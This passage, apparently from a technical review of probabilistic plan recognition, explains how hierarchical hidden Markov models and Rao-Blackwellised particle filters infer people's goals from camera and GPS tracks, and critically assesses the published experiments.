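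This is a particular problem for the AHMM, in which the exit stays fixed for the whole walk. A plain particle filter gives each sample one exit at the start. If a person bound for the east exit first detours west, resampling may remove most or all of the samples with that exit. If none are left, the filter can't recover the east exit from later sightings.

### Sampling less and calculating more

Rao-Blackwellisation means sampling only some of the hidden variables and calculating the rest exactly. It reduces the random error because the total variance of any quantity X splits into two parts:

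Var(X) = Var(E[X | Y]) + E[Var(X | Y)].

Here E means the average. If the computer samples Y and calculates the average of X given Y, only the first part remains.

In the room with two doors, the probability of the east exit after one northward step is 0.684. If the computer estimates this by drawing both a door and an exit for each sample, each sample counts as 1 or 0, with a variance of 0.684 × 0.316, or 0.216. If it draws only the door and looks up the probability of the east exit given that door, each sample contributes either 0.818 or 0.111, and the variance is 0.077. The first method therefore needs about 2.8 times as many samples for the same precision.

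The exact calculation for each sample takes extra time, so the method is worthwhile only if that calculation is fast. Doucet and colleagues give the example of a robot mapping a grid of black and white cells while its own position is uncertain. A 10 by 10 grid has 2¹⁰⁰ possible maps, but if the robot's path is known, each cell's colour can be calculated separately and easily. They sampled the path, calculated the colours exactly and got good results with only 100 samples.

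For the AHMM, the belief chain provides the cheap exact part. Bui and colleagues sample the cells and the ending levels, which are exactly what the chain requires, and calculate the policies. The sampled endings fix when each policy started and stopped, and the sampled cells remove the remaining loops from the network. Each sample is an imagined walk with its own belief chain, and when a new sighting arrives, the algorithm does the following:

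1. For each sample, it uses the chain to predict the next cell, combines this prediction with the sighting by Bayes' rule, and draws a cell from the result.
2. It multiplies the sample's weight by the probability that the chain had given to the sighting.
3. Starting from the new cell, it works up the levels, drawing a policy and an ending flag at each, until it draws a flag that is false. The level below that one is l. It then throws away the policies it drew.
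4. It updates the chain exactly, as if the drawn cell and l were facts.
5. To estimate the probability of a policy, it reads that probability from every chain and takes the weighted average.

Their implementation also resamples, which they call crucial for controlling the error over time.

Suppose a blurred sighting falls near a doorway. One sample may place the person just inside the room, so its room policy continues. Another may place the person just beyond the door, so its room policy ends and its chain gets a new link. The algorithm can keep both samples, because later sightings will change their weights. If three samples have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and their chains give the east exit probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, the estimated probability of the east exit is 0.40 + 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.60.

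In the eight-room building, the third step involves no choice, because the cells determine when someone leaves a room or a wing. The step matters when a policy can stop inside its own region. For example, someone looking for a free desk may or may not settle at the one they have reached.

Updating N samples takes time proportional to N on average, written O(N), because each chain usually changes only near the bottom. When the observer asks for a prediction, the algorithm may have to process every level of each chain, which takes O(NK) time. Plain sampling also takes O(NK) time, but it draws a policy at every level, and its accuracy tends to decline as levels are added. The hybrid draws only the cell and the ending level, however tall the hierarchy is, so Bui and colleagues conclude that its sampling error doesn't depend on K.

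The method can again require a lot of computation if a state includes much more than a position. With 20 additional yes-or-no facts, such as whether each door is locked, there are over a million states for each cell. Bui and colleagues suggest working out the next state separately for each action, since one action usually changes only a few of these facts. The calculation then stays manageable as long as the facts don't depend on each other in complicated ways.

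### Other ways to divide the variables

The best choice of variables to sample depends on the model. In a related hierarchical model, Tran and colleagues, including Bui and Venkatesh, sampled only the ending levels and calculated all the states exactly. Their method makes repeated passes through a complete sequence instead of updating during the walk. On simulated sequences of 30 steps with four levels, it took about ten rounds to find the most likely states in most cases, but the probabilities were still improving very slowly after 500 rounds. Finding the most likely destination may therefore take much less computation than calculating its probability accurately.

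Wang, Guralnik and Dixon (2025), in *Rao-Blackwellized particle filter for agent's intention inference*, reverse Bui and colleagues' approach by sampling the goal and calculating the position. Their goal is a circle anywhere in a region, rather than one of a few exits. Its centre, radius and arrival time are unknown, so a table of every possible goal would be infinitely long. They assume that the agent is drawn straight towards the centre, with some random disturbance. Once the goal is fixed, a standard formula called the Kalman filter can track the position. This suits open ground, but inside a building, walls often block the straight line to the goal.

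One disadvantage of sampling goals is that each sample keeps the same goal until resampling removes it. Wang and colleagues therefore need many samples to cover the possibilities, and they restart some of them at random places after each resampling. They also warn against averaging the goals' locations, because the average of three distant goals that are about equally likely may lie outside all three. Bui and colleagues' algorithm avoids this problem because it averages the probabilities of named exits instead.

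Rao-Blackwellisation also allows far fewer samples to be used outside goal recognition. In *Enhancing Computational Efficiency in State-Space Models Using Rao-Blackwellization and 2-Step Approximation* (2024), estimating a trend in a noisy series took 10,000 samples with the technique, instead of 100,000 or 1,000,000 without it. *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* (2026) uses it for planning when the planner can't observe the state directly, because it needs fewer samples.

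### The test in the simulated building

Bui and colleagues compared their hybrid with plain sampling on simulated walks through the eight-room building, with sightings blurred over neighbouring cells. Plain sampling was a strong baseline because it included evidence reversal and resampling. For each number of samples, they ran each algorithm 50 times and measured how much the estimated exit probabilities varied between runs.

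For both methods, the standard deviation was close to c/√N, the usual pattern for random sampling. The constant c was about 0.26 for plain sampling and 0.055 for the hybrid, with N in thousands of samples, as labelled on Bui and colleagues' graphs. The table gives the results for each method. Solving c/√N = 0.01 gives the number of samples needed for a standard deviation of 0.01.

| | Plain sampling | Hybrid |
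|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation with 1,000 samples | 0.26 | 0.055 |
| Samples needed for a standard deviation of 0.01 | 676,000 | about 30,000 |
| Computing time per 1,000 samples at each update | 0.035 seconds | 0.08 seconds |

Plain sampling is almost useless with 1,000 samples, because its estimate for an exit with a true probability of 0.5 could easily be 0.25 in one run and 0.75 in the next. If the samples were independent draws from the correct belief state, the standard deviation would be at most 0.016. The much larger spread suggests that most of the plain filter's samples were copies of one another or had very little weight.

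The hybrid needs about 1/22 as many samples as plain sampling for the same precision, but each one takes a little over twice as long. To compare the methods fairly, Bui and colleagues multiplied the variance by the computing time, a product that hardly depends on the number of samples. It was about 0.0018 for plain sampling and 0.000235 for the hybrid, which is nearly eight times lower. The curves they fitted to the data imply a slightly larger gain. According to those curves, an update with a standard deviation of 0.01 would take about 24 seconds with plain sampling and 2.4 seconds with the hybrid. The 24-second figure is an extrapolation, because their tests went up to only about 50,000 samples.

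The test gives good evidence that the hybrid is more efficient in a building with three levels. It doesn't show whether the error stays the same as K grows, which would require testing hierarchies of different heights. Bui and colleagues measured how much the estimates varied between runs rather than how far they were from the exact answer, which could have been calculated for such a small building. The variation is still a reasonable guide to the error, because both methods' estimates approach the exact answer as the number of samples increases.

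The exact answer is the probability that follows from the model, which may be wrong about the person. In the room with two doors, if someone is certainly heading for the north door, the model gives a probability of 0.82 that they will leave by the east exit. This figure is based on the assumption that people bound for that exit choose the north door nine times in ten. If they choose it only half the time, the correct probability is 0.71, but both algorithms would still converge on 0.82, the hybrid faster than the other.

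Precise calculation also can't separate goals that lead to the same movements, as may happen with the north and east exits before someone reaches the central door. *WoRD* (2026) infers goals from noisy measurements with a diffusion model, a neural network that generates samples by gradually removing noise. It points out that the best routes to different goals may share a long opening stretch.

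## People tracked by cameras in an office corridor and laboratory

Bui and colleagues also ran their algorithm on tracking data from real people in part of Curtin University in Perth. The area contained a corridor with a left and a right entrance, a computer vision laboratory and two offices. Six fixed cameras with overlapping views covered most of the floor. About twice a second, tracking software used the images to estimate a person's position on a grid of cells. These estimates were unreliable because the video was noisy and objects sometimes blocked the cameras' view of people. The observation model therefore included some probability that a person in one cell would be reported in a neighbouring one.

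The system ran in real time on two computers with 1 GHz processors. The hybrid algorithm was again more efficient than plain sampling on the camera data. The product of variance and computing time was about 0.011 for the hybrid and 0.06 for plain sampling, a roughly fivefold improvement, compared with nearly eightfold in the simulated building.

### The policies for the corridor and laboratory

Bui and colleagues divided the floor into seven small regions: the corridor, the two offices, the areas around a Linux server, an NT server and a printer, and the remaining free space in the laboratory. They then wrote policies at three levels.

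| Level | Region | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Whole area | Leave by the left entrance; leave by the right entrance |
| Middle | Corridor and offices | Exit by the left entrance, the right entrance or the laboratory door |
| Middle | Laboratory | One policy, for a typical laboratory user |
| Bottom | Linux server | Use the server; pass through |
| Bottom | NT server, printer and each office | Similar policies to those for the Linux server |
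| Bottom | Corridor | One policy for each destination |
| Bottom | Free space in the laboratory | One policy for each destination; walk around |

In the simulated building, every policy was for leaving a region. Here, some bottom-level policies described what a person does inside a region, so the system could try to recognise someone who stops to use a machine.

### Two minutes with no evidence about the exit

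The published results follow two people who were in the area at the same time. Person 1 first walked towards the left entrance, and the probability of leaving by that entrance rose. Person 1 then went into the laboratory and walked about among the machines. The probability hardly changed from about time step 50 until step 310, a little over two minutes.

The line is flat because the laboratory has only one middle-level policy. People bound for either entrance follow that policy while they are in the laboratory, so their movement there doesn't change the odds between the two entrances.

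Real walks through the laboratory may well have contained evidence about the exit. Bui and colleagues mention in a footnote that different groups of laboratory users might each need their own policy. Separate policies could let the model use this evidence from the same camera observations. Suppose, as a constructed example, that the modeller had written one policy for long working sessions and another for quick visits. People leaving by the left entrance follow the long-session policy with probability 0.8, and people leaving by the right entrance follow it with probability 0.3. If the left entrance has a probability of 0.6 when the person walks in, and the person's movements then make a long session certain, the odds on the left entrance rise from 1.5 to 4, which raises its probability to 0.8.

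The model fixes a person's exit at the start of the walk, so it cannot represent someone who is undecided. The flat line therefore does not show that person 1 was still deciding how to leave, though an operator could easily misread it that way.

At step 310, person 1 left the laboratory, turned right and went into one of the offices, and the probability that they were heading for the left entrance fell. It rose again and approached 1 when they came out of the office, turned left and walked towards that entrance. The fall probably reflects another gap in the hierarchy. All three middle-level policies for the corridor and offices are for leaving that space, so the model can treat a visit to an office only as a stage on the way to a door. A right turn towards an office therefore counts at first as evidence that the person is leaving on the right.

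### Standing at a server and walking around

Person 1 also spent time beside the Linux server. At first, the system gave "using the Linux server" and "passing through" the same probability. As the person stayed in one place, it gave "using the Linux server" a higher probability, which was correct.

A constructed example shows how standing still can reveal whether a person is using the server or passing through. Suppose a person using the server stays in the same cell from one observation to the next with probability 0.9, and a person passing through does so with probability 0.5. Each observation of the person standing still multiplies the odds on "using" by 1.8. After five of them, or two and a half seconds, the probability of "using" rises from 0.5 to 0.95. The steps here are direct evidence about the policy in question, so they aren't subject to the limit on how much steps in a room can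 reveal about the exit.

But someone who stopped beside the server to read a text message would get the same label. If the modellers had added a policy for waiting beside the server, with the same probability of staying put, observing the person stand still for longer would not have distinguished the two policies.

Person 2 wandered around the free space in the laboratory from step 180 to step 260, or for about 40 seconds. The system correctly recognised this as walking around because Bui and colleagues had written a policy for that behaviour. Without that policy, the system would have had to divide its probability among the destinations, and the most likely destination would probably have changed each time person 2 turned. Even with the policy, the system could not have distinguished somebody stretching their legs from somebody looking for a dropped key.

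### No accuracy rate

These results are all sensible, but they come from two tracks chosen as illustrations. Bui and colleagues do not report how often the camera system's most probable exit was the right one, or how often the system mistook one activity for another. Accuracy on exits would have been easy to measure, because the correct exit is known once a person leaves. For activities, someone would have had to watch the video and label it.

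A companion paper, *Hierarchical monitoring of people's behaviors in complex environments using multiple cameras* (Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2002), also presents its results as a demonstration that the system can answer questions about behaviour at several levels of detail.

The experiment is good evidence that the algorithm can run live on noisy camera data, but much weaker evidence that the system would correctly infer the goals of the next hundred people, especially as the modellers knew the laboratory and designed the hierarchy around what people usually did there. A system for a different building would need new policies, and learning them from recordings would be much more practical than designing them by hand.

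### Learning policies from recorded walks

Bui and colleagues point out that if someone has already cut the recordings into separate policies, learning the higher levels requires only counting. For example, if people leaving by the east exit chose the central door 45 times out of 50, the estimated probability of selecting that door is 0.9.

Without such cuts, the policies behind each track are hidden, and the usual method is expectation maximisation (EM). The computer starts with guessed probabilities and uses them to estimate which policies and places underlie each track. It then treats those estimates as counts, calculates new probabilities from them, and repeats both steps until the probabilities settle.

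In *Learning Hierarchical Models of Activity* (2004), Osentoski, Manfredi and Mahadevan used EM to learn AHMMs at the University of Massachusetts. They placed a robot with a laser range finder at the end of a laboratory corridor and located a walking person by comparing successive scans to find the direction in which the readings had changed most. They recorded six types of walk in the laboratory and eight in the entryway of a building. They also used another group's recordings of eleven types of walk in a home.

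The training sets contained only 18 walks in the laboratory and 64 in the entryway. The home recordings contained only three examples of each type, so Osentoski and colleagues used cross-validation, repeatedly training on some of the walks and testing on the others. They compared models with one and two levels of behaviour. In some tests they labelled each training walk by type, and in others the model had to group the walks without labels. The table gives the percentage of test walks that each model classified correctly.

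| | Laboratory | Entryway | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 17 | 12.5 | 9 |
| One level, without labels | 61 | 75 | 58 |
| Two levels, without labels | 83 | 75 | 61 |
| One level, with labels | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| Two levels, with labels | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Osentoski and colleagues conclude that hierarchical models do better when classification is especially difficult. Without labels, the percentages for the laboratory correspond to 15 of 18 walks classified correctly by the two-level model and 11 by the one-level model. In the home the difference was one walk out of 33, and in the entryway there was none. An advantage would be most useful in the laboratory, because different types of walk there shared most of their route, but four extra correct walks are weak evidence of one.

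The models trained with labels made almost no errors. However, the test walks were all of types included in the training data. If a person had taken a seventh route through the laboratory, the models would still have assigned it to one of the six.

Osentoski and colleagues also had to intervene in the models trained without labels. When they let the top-level behaviour end freely, the models learned behaviours that changed frequently during a walk. To get one behaviour per walk, the researchers had to fix the probabilities so that the top level never ended. The models therefore did not learn the persistence that makes a top-level policy look like an intention, because the researchers had built it in.

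### Faster learning and routes that merge

Osentoski and colleagues used exact calculation inside EM, which quickly requires too much computation as levels are added. Johns and Mahadevan (2005), in *A Variational Learning Algorithm for the Abstract Hidden Markov Model*, replaced it with an approximation. Their method treats all the hidden variables as independent, then adjusts the probabilities of each in turn until the simplified distribution is as close as possible to the real one. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of levels.

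When the models learned from the entryway walks without labels, one round of learning took 71 seconds for the approximate two-level model and 284 for the exact one. The difference was much smaller for the one-level models, at 52 seconds and 65. The approximate models gave the recorded tracks a lower probability than the exact ones did, so they described the movement less well. With labels, the approximate models classified every laboratory walk correctly. In the entryway, the approximate two-level model misclassified one walk, for an accuracy of 97 per cent, while the other models made no errors.

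Johns and Mahadevan also invented a larger set of tracks, representing aircraft on fifteen routes across the United States. Every model they trained with labels scored 95 per cent on these. The errors came from two routes, Houston to Seattle and Houston to Portland. The models had only 50 hidden states to cover the whole map, and a single state covered the ends of both routes, so the two flights passed through identical sequences of states and no model could tell them apart. Johns and Mahadevan had included this pair to check that this would happen. The map was too coarse to record the evidence that would have separated the routes, unlike at Curtin, where the observer lacked a policy that would have made use of the evidence.

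Without labels, the models sometimes learned policies that did not correspond to destinations. For example, a flight from Chicago to Portland and a flight from Houston to Seattle followed different policies until their routes met, after which the most probable policy was the same for both. This policy represented a stretch of route that many flights share. It describes the tracks efficiently, but it would be a mistake to treat it as the goal of either flight.

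### Hierarchical hidden Markov models

Bui, Venkatesh and their colleagues meanwhile turned to a model closely related to the AHMM, the hierarchical hidden Markov model. In both models, behaviours call on lower-level behaviours and wait for them to end. The choice of the next lower-level behaviour depends on where the person is in an AHMM, but on which lower-level behaviour has just finished in a hierarchical hidden Markov model. This makes it easy for the latter to represent a sequence, such as going to the cupboard, then the fridge, then the table.

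The original version arranged behaviours in a tree, so two high-level behaviours could not share a lower-level one. Bui, Phung and Venkatesh removed this restriction in 2004. Sharing suits indoor movement because a walk from the fridge to the table is much the same whether the person is having coffee or a meal. A tree-shaped model has to learn that walk separately for each activity, from fewer examples. *Learning and detecting activities from movement trajectories* (2005) tested a model with sharing on tracks from a real indoor environment, and found that it was more accurate than a tree-shaped model or a flat one and needed less computation.

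In the same year, Nguyen and Venkatesh asked in *Discovery of Activity Structures Using the Hierarchical Hidden Markov Model* whether a computer could learn the sequences itself. Two cameras filmed a room, which the researchers divided into 24 cells, each about a metre across. The low-level behaviours were 12 walks between landmarks, such as from the door to the stove. The high-level behaviours were having coffee, having a snack and having a meal. At first, each high-level behaviour could use any of the 12 walks in any order. The computer then estimated the probability of each link from 45 labelled recordings, and the researchers removed the links with very low probabilities.

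They compared two ways of training a model. One model learned everything at once from the 45 recordings. The other learned how people move on each walk from 15 separate examples of it, before learning the sequences. On 30 new recordings, both models identified the high-level behaviour correctly every time. But the model trained all at once identified the current walk correctly only 21.3 per cent of the time, compared with 86.5 per cent for the one trained in two phases.

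A recogniser can therefore correctly identify what someone is doing overall while usually being wrong about the stage they have reached. This may not matter for goal recognition, but it means the first model failed at plan recognition.

The perfect score for high-level behaviours may also be due more to an easy task than to good models. In the learned structures, having coffee always begins with a walk from the door to the cupboard. The only other walks from the door lead to the TV chair, in the structure for a snack, and to the stove, in the structure for a meal. The first few steps may have been almost enough to identify the activity.

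Errors about position can get into the structure the model learns. In the learned model, people having coffee occasionally walk from the fridge to the TV chair, and their next walk is almost always from the fridge to the dining table. This sequence is impossible because the first walk ends at the chair and the second starts at the fridge. Nguyen and Venkatesh explain that the chair is close to the fridge, so the model can treat the end of one walk as the start of the other.

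### How long people stay in one place

The Linux server example depended on how long person 1 stood still, and both kinds of model represent such durations badly. In their basic form, a person in a cell is equally likely to leave at every step, however long they have been there. Suppose people spend 12 seconds at a stove on average and the model takes one step per second. The probability of leaving is then one twelfth each second. Real cooks are much more regular than this model predicts, since it makes one second the most likely length of stay, with 23 per cent of people leaving within three seconds and 12 per cent staying for more than 24.

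In *Activity Recognition and Abnormality Detection with the Switching Hidden Semi-Markov Model*, Duong, Bui and colleagues dealt with the problem by dividing each stay into a few hidden phases. In the simplest case, the person must pass through them all in order before leaving. With three phases averaging four seconds each, the average stay at the stove is still 12 seconds, but the probability of leaving within three seconds falls from 23 per cent to under 2 per cent.

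Duong and colleagues tested this in a kitchen with four cameras and a morning routine of six activities, including making breakfast, washing up and reading the newspaper over coffee. They used 40 recordings for training and 40 for testing. The training recordings were not labelled or divided by activity, but the researchers gave the model the number of activities and the cells each one used. The hierarchical model with durations classified activities better than both a hierarchical hidden Markov model without durations and a flat model with them.

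The researchers had in mind a house that would alert a caregiver if an elderly occupant's routine changed, so they made 18 further recordings in which a person spent too little or too much time in some place. The model learned the usual durations from normal mornings and looked for stays that did not fit them, without any training on abnormal behaviour. Again it did better than the two alternatives. This partly solves a problem with Bayes' rule, which compares the listed explanations but does not show when all of them are poor. If someone stands at the stove for ten minutes, the system can detect that this is unusual for making breakfast, even though it has no policy for whatever has gone wrong.

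## Errands with several stops, and agents acting together

An office worker sends a document from a computer, collects it from the printer and leaves. If the printer has run out of paper, the errand also includes a trip to the paper store and back. An AHMM can't represent this properly, because each policy chooses the next sub-policy from the person's current cell alone, with no record of the stops already made.

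Suppose the errand policy chooses at the door of the computer room between leaving and visiting the computer, and each visit ends back at the door. A worker who has just arrived should visit the computer, and one who has come back from it should leave. Both stand on the same cell, so the policy must give them the same probability p of visiting the computer. The probability of exactly one visit is then p × (1 − p), which is at most a quarter. With p = 0.5, half the simulated workers leave without using the computer, and a quarter use it at least twice.

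The laboratory policy in the first camera system had a similar weakness. Bui and colleagues meant it to cover typical use of the laboratory, such as going to the Linux server and then to the printer. Position can partly replace memory, since the policy can favour the printer whenever someone leaves the area around the server. But someone who has worked at the server and someone who has only walked past may leave the area by the same cell, and the policy then gives both the same chance of going to the printer next.

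### A memory for each policy

*A General Model for Online Probabilistic Plan Recognition* (Bui, 2003) extends the AHMM to the abstract hidden Markov memory model (AHMEM). Each policy has a memory variable and selects its next sub-policy based on the current cell and the value in memory. When that sub-policy ends, the memory takes a new value, with probabilities that depend on the old one. The table gives a made-up version of the printing errand in which one printer in five is out of paper.

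| Memory | Next sub-policy | Memory after the sub-policy ends |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing done | Go to the computer | Document sent |
| Document sent | Go to the printer | Pages collected (0.8) or no paper (0.2) |
| No paper | Go to the paper store | Paper fetched |
| Paper fetched | Go to the printer | Pages collected |
| Pages collected | Leave | None, because the errand is over |

The cameras can't see into the paper tray, so the observer has to infer this part of the memory from what the person does next. When the person first turns away from the printer, the odds that the tray is empty are 1 to 4. If the next few steps are four times as likely for someone going to the paper store as for someone leaving, the odds become even.

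A modeller could avoid the extra variable by making the memory part of the state, so that "at the door with nothing done" and "at the door with the document sent" would be two different states. This would work well enough for a single policy, but every level has a policy with its own memory, and the state would have to include all of these memories. With five memory values at each level, every cell would become 125 states for three levels and almost ten million for ten.

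Adding memory to the state would also lose the main advantage of the hybrid algorithm, which samples the state and calculates the policies exactly. The algorithm would have to sample the memories too, and each level would add more of them. Keeping the memories separate lets it calculate them exactly, along with the policies.

Theorem 1, which separates the levels above a policy from the levels below it, still holds when policies have memory. A policy's memory starts when the policy starts and changes only when one of its sub-policies ends. The higher levels affect this memory only by choosing the policy at a particular time and place. An observer who knows the policy and when and where it started therefore learns nothing more about the higher levels from its memory. The belief chain has the same structure, except that each policy is now paired with its memory. If every level has four policies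 and five memory values, a link needs at most 20 × 20 = 400 entries instead of 16, but the size of the chain still grows linearly with the number of levels.

Bui tested the AHMEM on tracks from five cameras covering two rooms and a corridor. The program correctly inferred that a person was on the "print" errand and which stage of it they had reached. With 3,000 samples, it took about 0.9 seconds to process each observation, so at the first camera system's rate of two sightings a second, it would have fallen behind unless it skipped some. In the same year, Nguyen and colleagues applied the AHMEM to people tracked by several cameras indoors and showed that it could recognise their behaviour in real time.

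Recognising the stage is an achievement, since one of the later kitchen models often got it wrong. But the "print" result is a demonstration and doesn't show how often the system would mistake one errand for another.

### Grammars that depend on the state

Pynadath and Wellman had already represented sequences another way, using a grammar, in their model of motorway driving. A grammar is a set of rules for replacing one symbol with a string of others. In theirs, "drive" can become "pass, then drive", and "pass" can become "move left, then move right". They called it a probabilistic state-dependent grammar because the probability of each rule depends on the current state. For example, a driver who prefers to go slower than the car in front is very unlikely to choose "pass".

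The driver's place in the string serves as a memory, so someone who has finished "move left" as part of passing will go on to "move right", whatever lane changes they made earlier. Bui and colleagues showed that their own model, the AHMM, corresponds to a grammar in which a policy can only call one sub-policy and then either choose again or stop. A state-dependent grammar lets a policy call several sub-policies in a fixed order before it chooses again. To add such strings to an AHMM, the modeller only has to replace the policy's ending flag with a counter.

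The full traffic grammar has 40 rules and 15 state features. Three of these features describe the driver's mind: preferred speed, intended exit and aggressiveness. Pynadath and Wellman left the driver's beliefs out of the state where they could, because tracking hidden features takes a lot of computation. A driver may miss the intended exit, so they gave passing a small probability even at that exit. This accounts for the behaviour without an extra variable, but an observer can't use the grammar to infer whether the driver noticed the exit.

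Grammars are less convenient when the order of the stops doesn't matter. *Intention Recognition for Partial-Order Plans* criticises state-dependent grammars for scaling badly here, because the modeller has to list the possible orders. Six errands in any order would need 720 strings, whereas a memory that records which errands are done needs only 64 values, since each errand is either done or not.

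### The false independence assumption

A complete belief state for the traffic grammar would have more than 10²⁵ entries. Pynadath and Wellman therefore stored the probabilities for each level of the hierarchy separately, given the current state. This belief state grows only in proportion to the number of levels, and a full update took one second of processor time. They presented the method as exact, and Bui and colleagues accepted this in 2002, though they expected an exact method to become exponentially slower as levels were added. A year later, Bui found that the published method rests on a false independence assumption.

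The stored probabilities leave out when and where each policy started, which the observer must know for Theorem 1 to apply. A constructed example shows what goes wrong without this information. Suppose there are two equally likely errands:

- On the first, the person uses the printer, which means standing still for one time step and then stepping back.
- On the second, the person reads a notice beside the printer, which means standing still for one step, and then uses the printer in the same way.

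The observer sees the person stand still for one step and then step back. This must be the first errand, because on the second the person would still be standing there. But a method with separate tables leaves each errand at 50 per cent. After the first step, its tables correctly show that the errands are equally likely, that the person's next step will be part of using the printer, and that the person is equally likely to be at the start of it or halfway through. The tables don't record that "halfway through" goes with the first errand and "at the start" with the second. When the person steps back, the method correctly infers that they were halfway through, but it can't use this to tell which errand they are on.

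The observer in this example sees every position perfectly, so better sensors would not help. Pynadath and Wellman's evaluation could not have revealed the error, because it measured the method's speed, not the accuracy of its probabilities. The method may still be a useful approximation where different plans rarely reach the same sub-plan at different times. The hybrid algorithm avoids the error because each of its samples includes when each policy ended, and therefore when the next one began.

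### Hierarchies of machines

Planning research offered a more general solution to the problem of memory. In *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, Parr and Russell replaced each policy with a small machine that has its own internal states and can call other machines. They wanted to help an agent learn faster by having a programmer specify part of each machine, so that the agent only has to learn the choices left open. An observer, by contrast, needs a probability for each of those choices.

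These hierarchical abstract machines can easily represent a sequence, a branch or a loop. Bui and colleagues showed that an AHMM could in theory imitate any of these machines if the state included the internal states of all the machines currently running. They advised against this because the number of states would grow exponentially with the depth of the calls, as in the printing example. Instead, they suggested giving each machine's internal state its own variable in the network, which is close to what the AHMEM's memory does.

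### Several errands at once

Someone who prints a report, then posts a letter on the way to lunch, is following several plans. Goldman and colleagues built their model for this case. In their model, the agent starts by choosing a set of plans. The pending set contains the actions that are ready to be done next in any of those plans. The agent picks one of these actions at random and does it, which may make further actions ready. The agent can therefore interleave the plans in any way that respects the order within each one.

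In the space station example, an operator opens a panel and then checks the temperature. In the simplest version, only the plan for raising the temperature includes that check, so the operator is certain to be pursuing it. Opening the panel could belong to the plan for more power or the plan for more oxygen, and each has a probability of 0.66. These probabilities add up to more than one because the operator may be pursuing both plans. The model gives starting the generator and raising the thermostat a probability of 0.47 each as the next action, since the operator could continue either plan first.

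The model also assigns probabilities in the earlier case of the operator who never starts the oxygen unit. Once the generator is running, the power and oxygen plans each have a probability of 0.64. After the operator checks the temperature and raises the thermostat instead, the probability of the power plan rises to 0.83 and that of the oxygen plan falls to 0.31.

Goldman and colleagues also allow for actions that belong to no larger plan. Operators with nothing else to do often glance at the temperature, and if this is common enough, a glance is weak evidence that they intend to change it. An observer of movement faces the same difficulty when a person stops at a noticeboard.

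This model would be hard to apply to a trajectory because it takes named actions as evidence and does not represent the state of the world, including the agent's location. A step east along a corridor is not a task on a person's list, and it may bring them closer to both the printer and the post tray. Goldman and colleagues also did not claim to have an efficient algorithm.

The AHMM has an efficient algorithm but, like state-dependent grammars, allows only one top-level policy at a time. The AHMEM's memory doesn't remove this restriction, because it records progress within a single policy. A modeller could write a separate policy for each combination of errands, but ten errands have 1,023 possible combinations. Without these combined policies, the observer's model treats printing and posting a letter as mutually exclusive explanations, so a walk to the post tray counts as evidence against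 printing even if the person is doing both. Bui and colleagues left interleaved top-level policies to future work.

### Helpers and teams

When an observer helps an agent, the observer's own actions aren't evidence of the agent's intentions. Goldman and colleagues consider an agent who may be pursuing either or both of two plans. Both plans start with action a, then the first continues with b and the second with d. After the agent does a, each plan has a probability of two thirds. If the agent then does b, the first plan becomes certain and the second falls to one third, because an agent pursuing both might well have done d instead. If the observer does b on the agent's behalf, the next step of the first plan becomes possible, but both probabilities stay at two thirds because the agent didn't choose the action.

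Saria and Mahadevan (2004), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition in Multiagent Systems*, extended the AHMM to cooperating teams. Their hierarchy has joint policies at the top and individual policies below. In football, a joint policy for attacking calls a joint policy for a series of passes, which calls one for a single pass. The single-pass policy then calls an individual policy for each player, one for kicking the ball and the other for receiving it. Below this level, the players don't need to coordinate their footwork.

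The modeller has to decide how far down the hierarchy coordination should go. If each player has four individual policies, the lowest joint policy chooses among up to 16 combinations for two players and up to 1,024 for five. Coordinating every action would require a joint choice at each step.

Team members rarely finish at the same moment, so a joint policy also needs a rule for when it ends. Saria and Mahadevan analyse two. Under the "all" rule, the team moves on only when every member has finished, and those who finish early wait. This suits a pass, which isn't complete until one player has kicked the ball and the other has received it. Under the "any" rule, the team moves on as soon as one member finishes, and the others stop what they were doing. This suits two teammates chasing a loose ball, because the second should stop running once the first has reached it.

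Both rules let an observer explain movements that would be puzzling if the person were acting alone. Someone standing beside a door may have finished their part and be waiting for a colleague. Someone who turns back halfway across a room may be doing so because a colleague has succeeded.

The independence theorem also holds for teams. If the observer knows an agent's individual policy and when and where it started, the agent's steps give no further information about the joint policies or the teammates, so the same mixture of sampling and exact calculation works. The average computation per update grows in proportion to the number of agents under the "all" rule. It grows slightly faster under the "any" rule, because a larger team is more likely to include an agent that has just finished a high-level policy.

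Saria and Mahadevan tested the "all" rule on two simulated agents in a laboratory with a door at each end. The top-level policies were "exit together" and "exit separately", and telling them apart requires both agents' tracks. If all four pairings of agents and doors are equally likely, seeing one agent walk to the right-hand door leaves "exit together" at 50 per cent, however clear the track is. In the example, one agent ended up at the right-hand door and the other at the left. The probabilities estimated from 500 samples were similar to those calculated exactly.

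In the test of the "any" rule, both agents walked towards the left door after a knock, and one of them turned back when a telephone rang. Sampling again produced results similar to the exact ones. Saria and Mahadevan set the policies by hand and showed one pair of tracks for each rule, so the tests support the calculation but don't show how accurate the model is with real teams. The model also assumes that the agents are a team, so two strangers who happened to leave by different doors would fit "exit separately" as well as two colleagues who had agreed to split up.

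## One commuter's sixty days of GPS records

At Curtin, Bui and colleagues could write policies by hand because they knew the laboratory. A city has far too many places for that, and each resident uses a different few. In *Learning and Inferring Transportation Routines*, Liao, Patterson and colleagues (2007) built a similar model but used GPS records to learn its goals and routes. One person carried a small GPS unit for 60 days. The researchers trained the model on the first 30 days and tested it on the other 30. An earlier, shorter paper with the same title (Liao, Fox and Kautz, 2004) includes some tests and details that the 2007 paper leaves out.

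The researchers wanted to help people with cognitive impairments who could travel alone by bus if something warned them of mistakes. The model therefore had to predict where a person was going and detect when a trip had gone wrong.

### Streets, trip segments and goals

The model has three layers, and the middle and bottom ones each have two parts.

| Layer | Part | What it represents | Example |
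|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Novelty | Whether the person is keeping to their usual routine | Usual routine |
| Middle | Goal | The place the person is heading for | Workplace |
| Middle | Trip segment | A stage of the journey with a start, an end and one mode of transport | Bus from the stop near home to the stop near work |
| Bottom | Transport mode | Bus, foot, car or inside a building | Bus |
| Bottom | Street position | The person's street, distance along it and speed, and the location of their car | Halfway along a block, at 30 km/h |

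The bottom layer restricts the person's location to a map of streets and footpaths. A GPS reading often falls between two streets, so the model assigns it to a nearby street with a probability that depends on the distance. The transport mode affects the person's likely speed and limits what they can do next, since they can board a bus only near a bus stop and drive only from where they left the car. If the GPS signal disappears for a long time, the model places the person inside a building.

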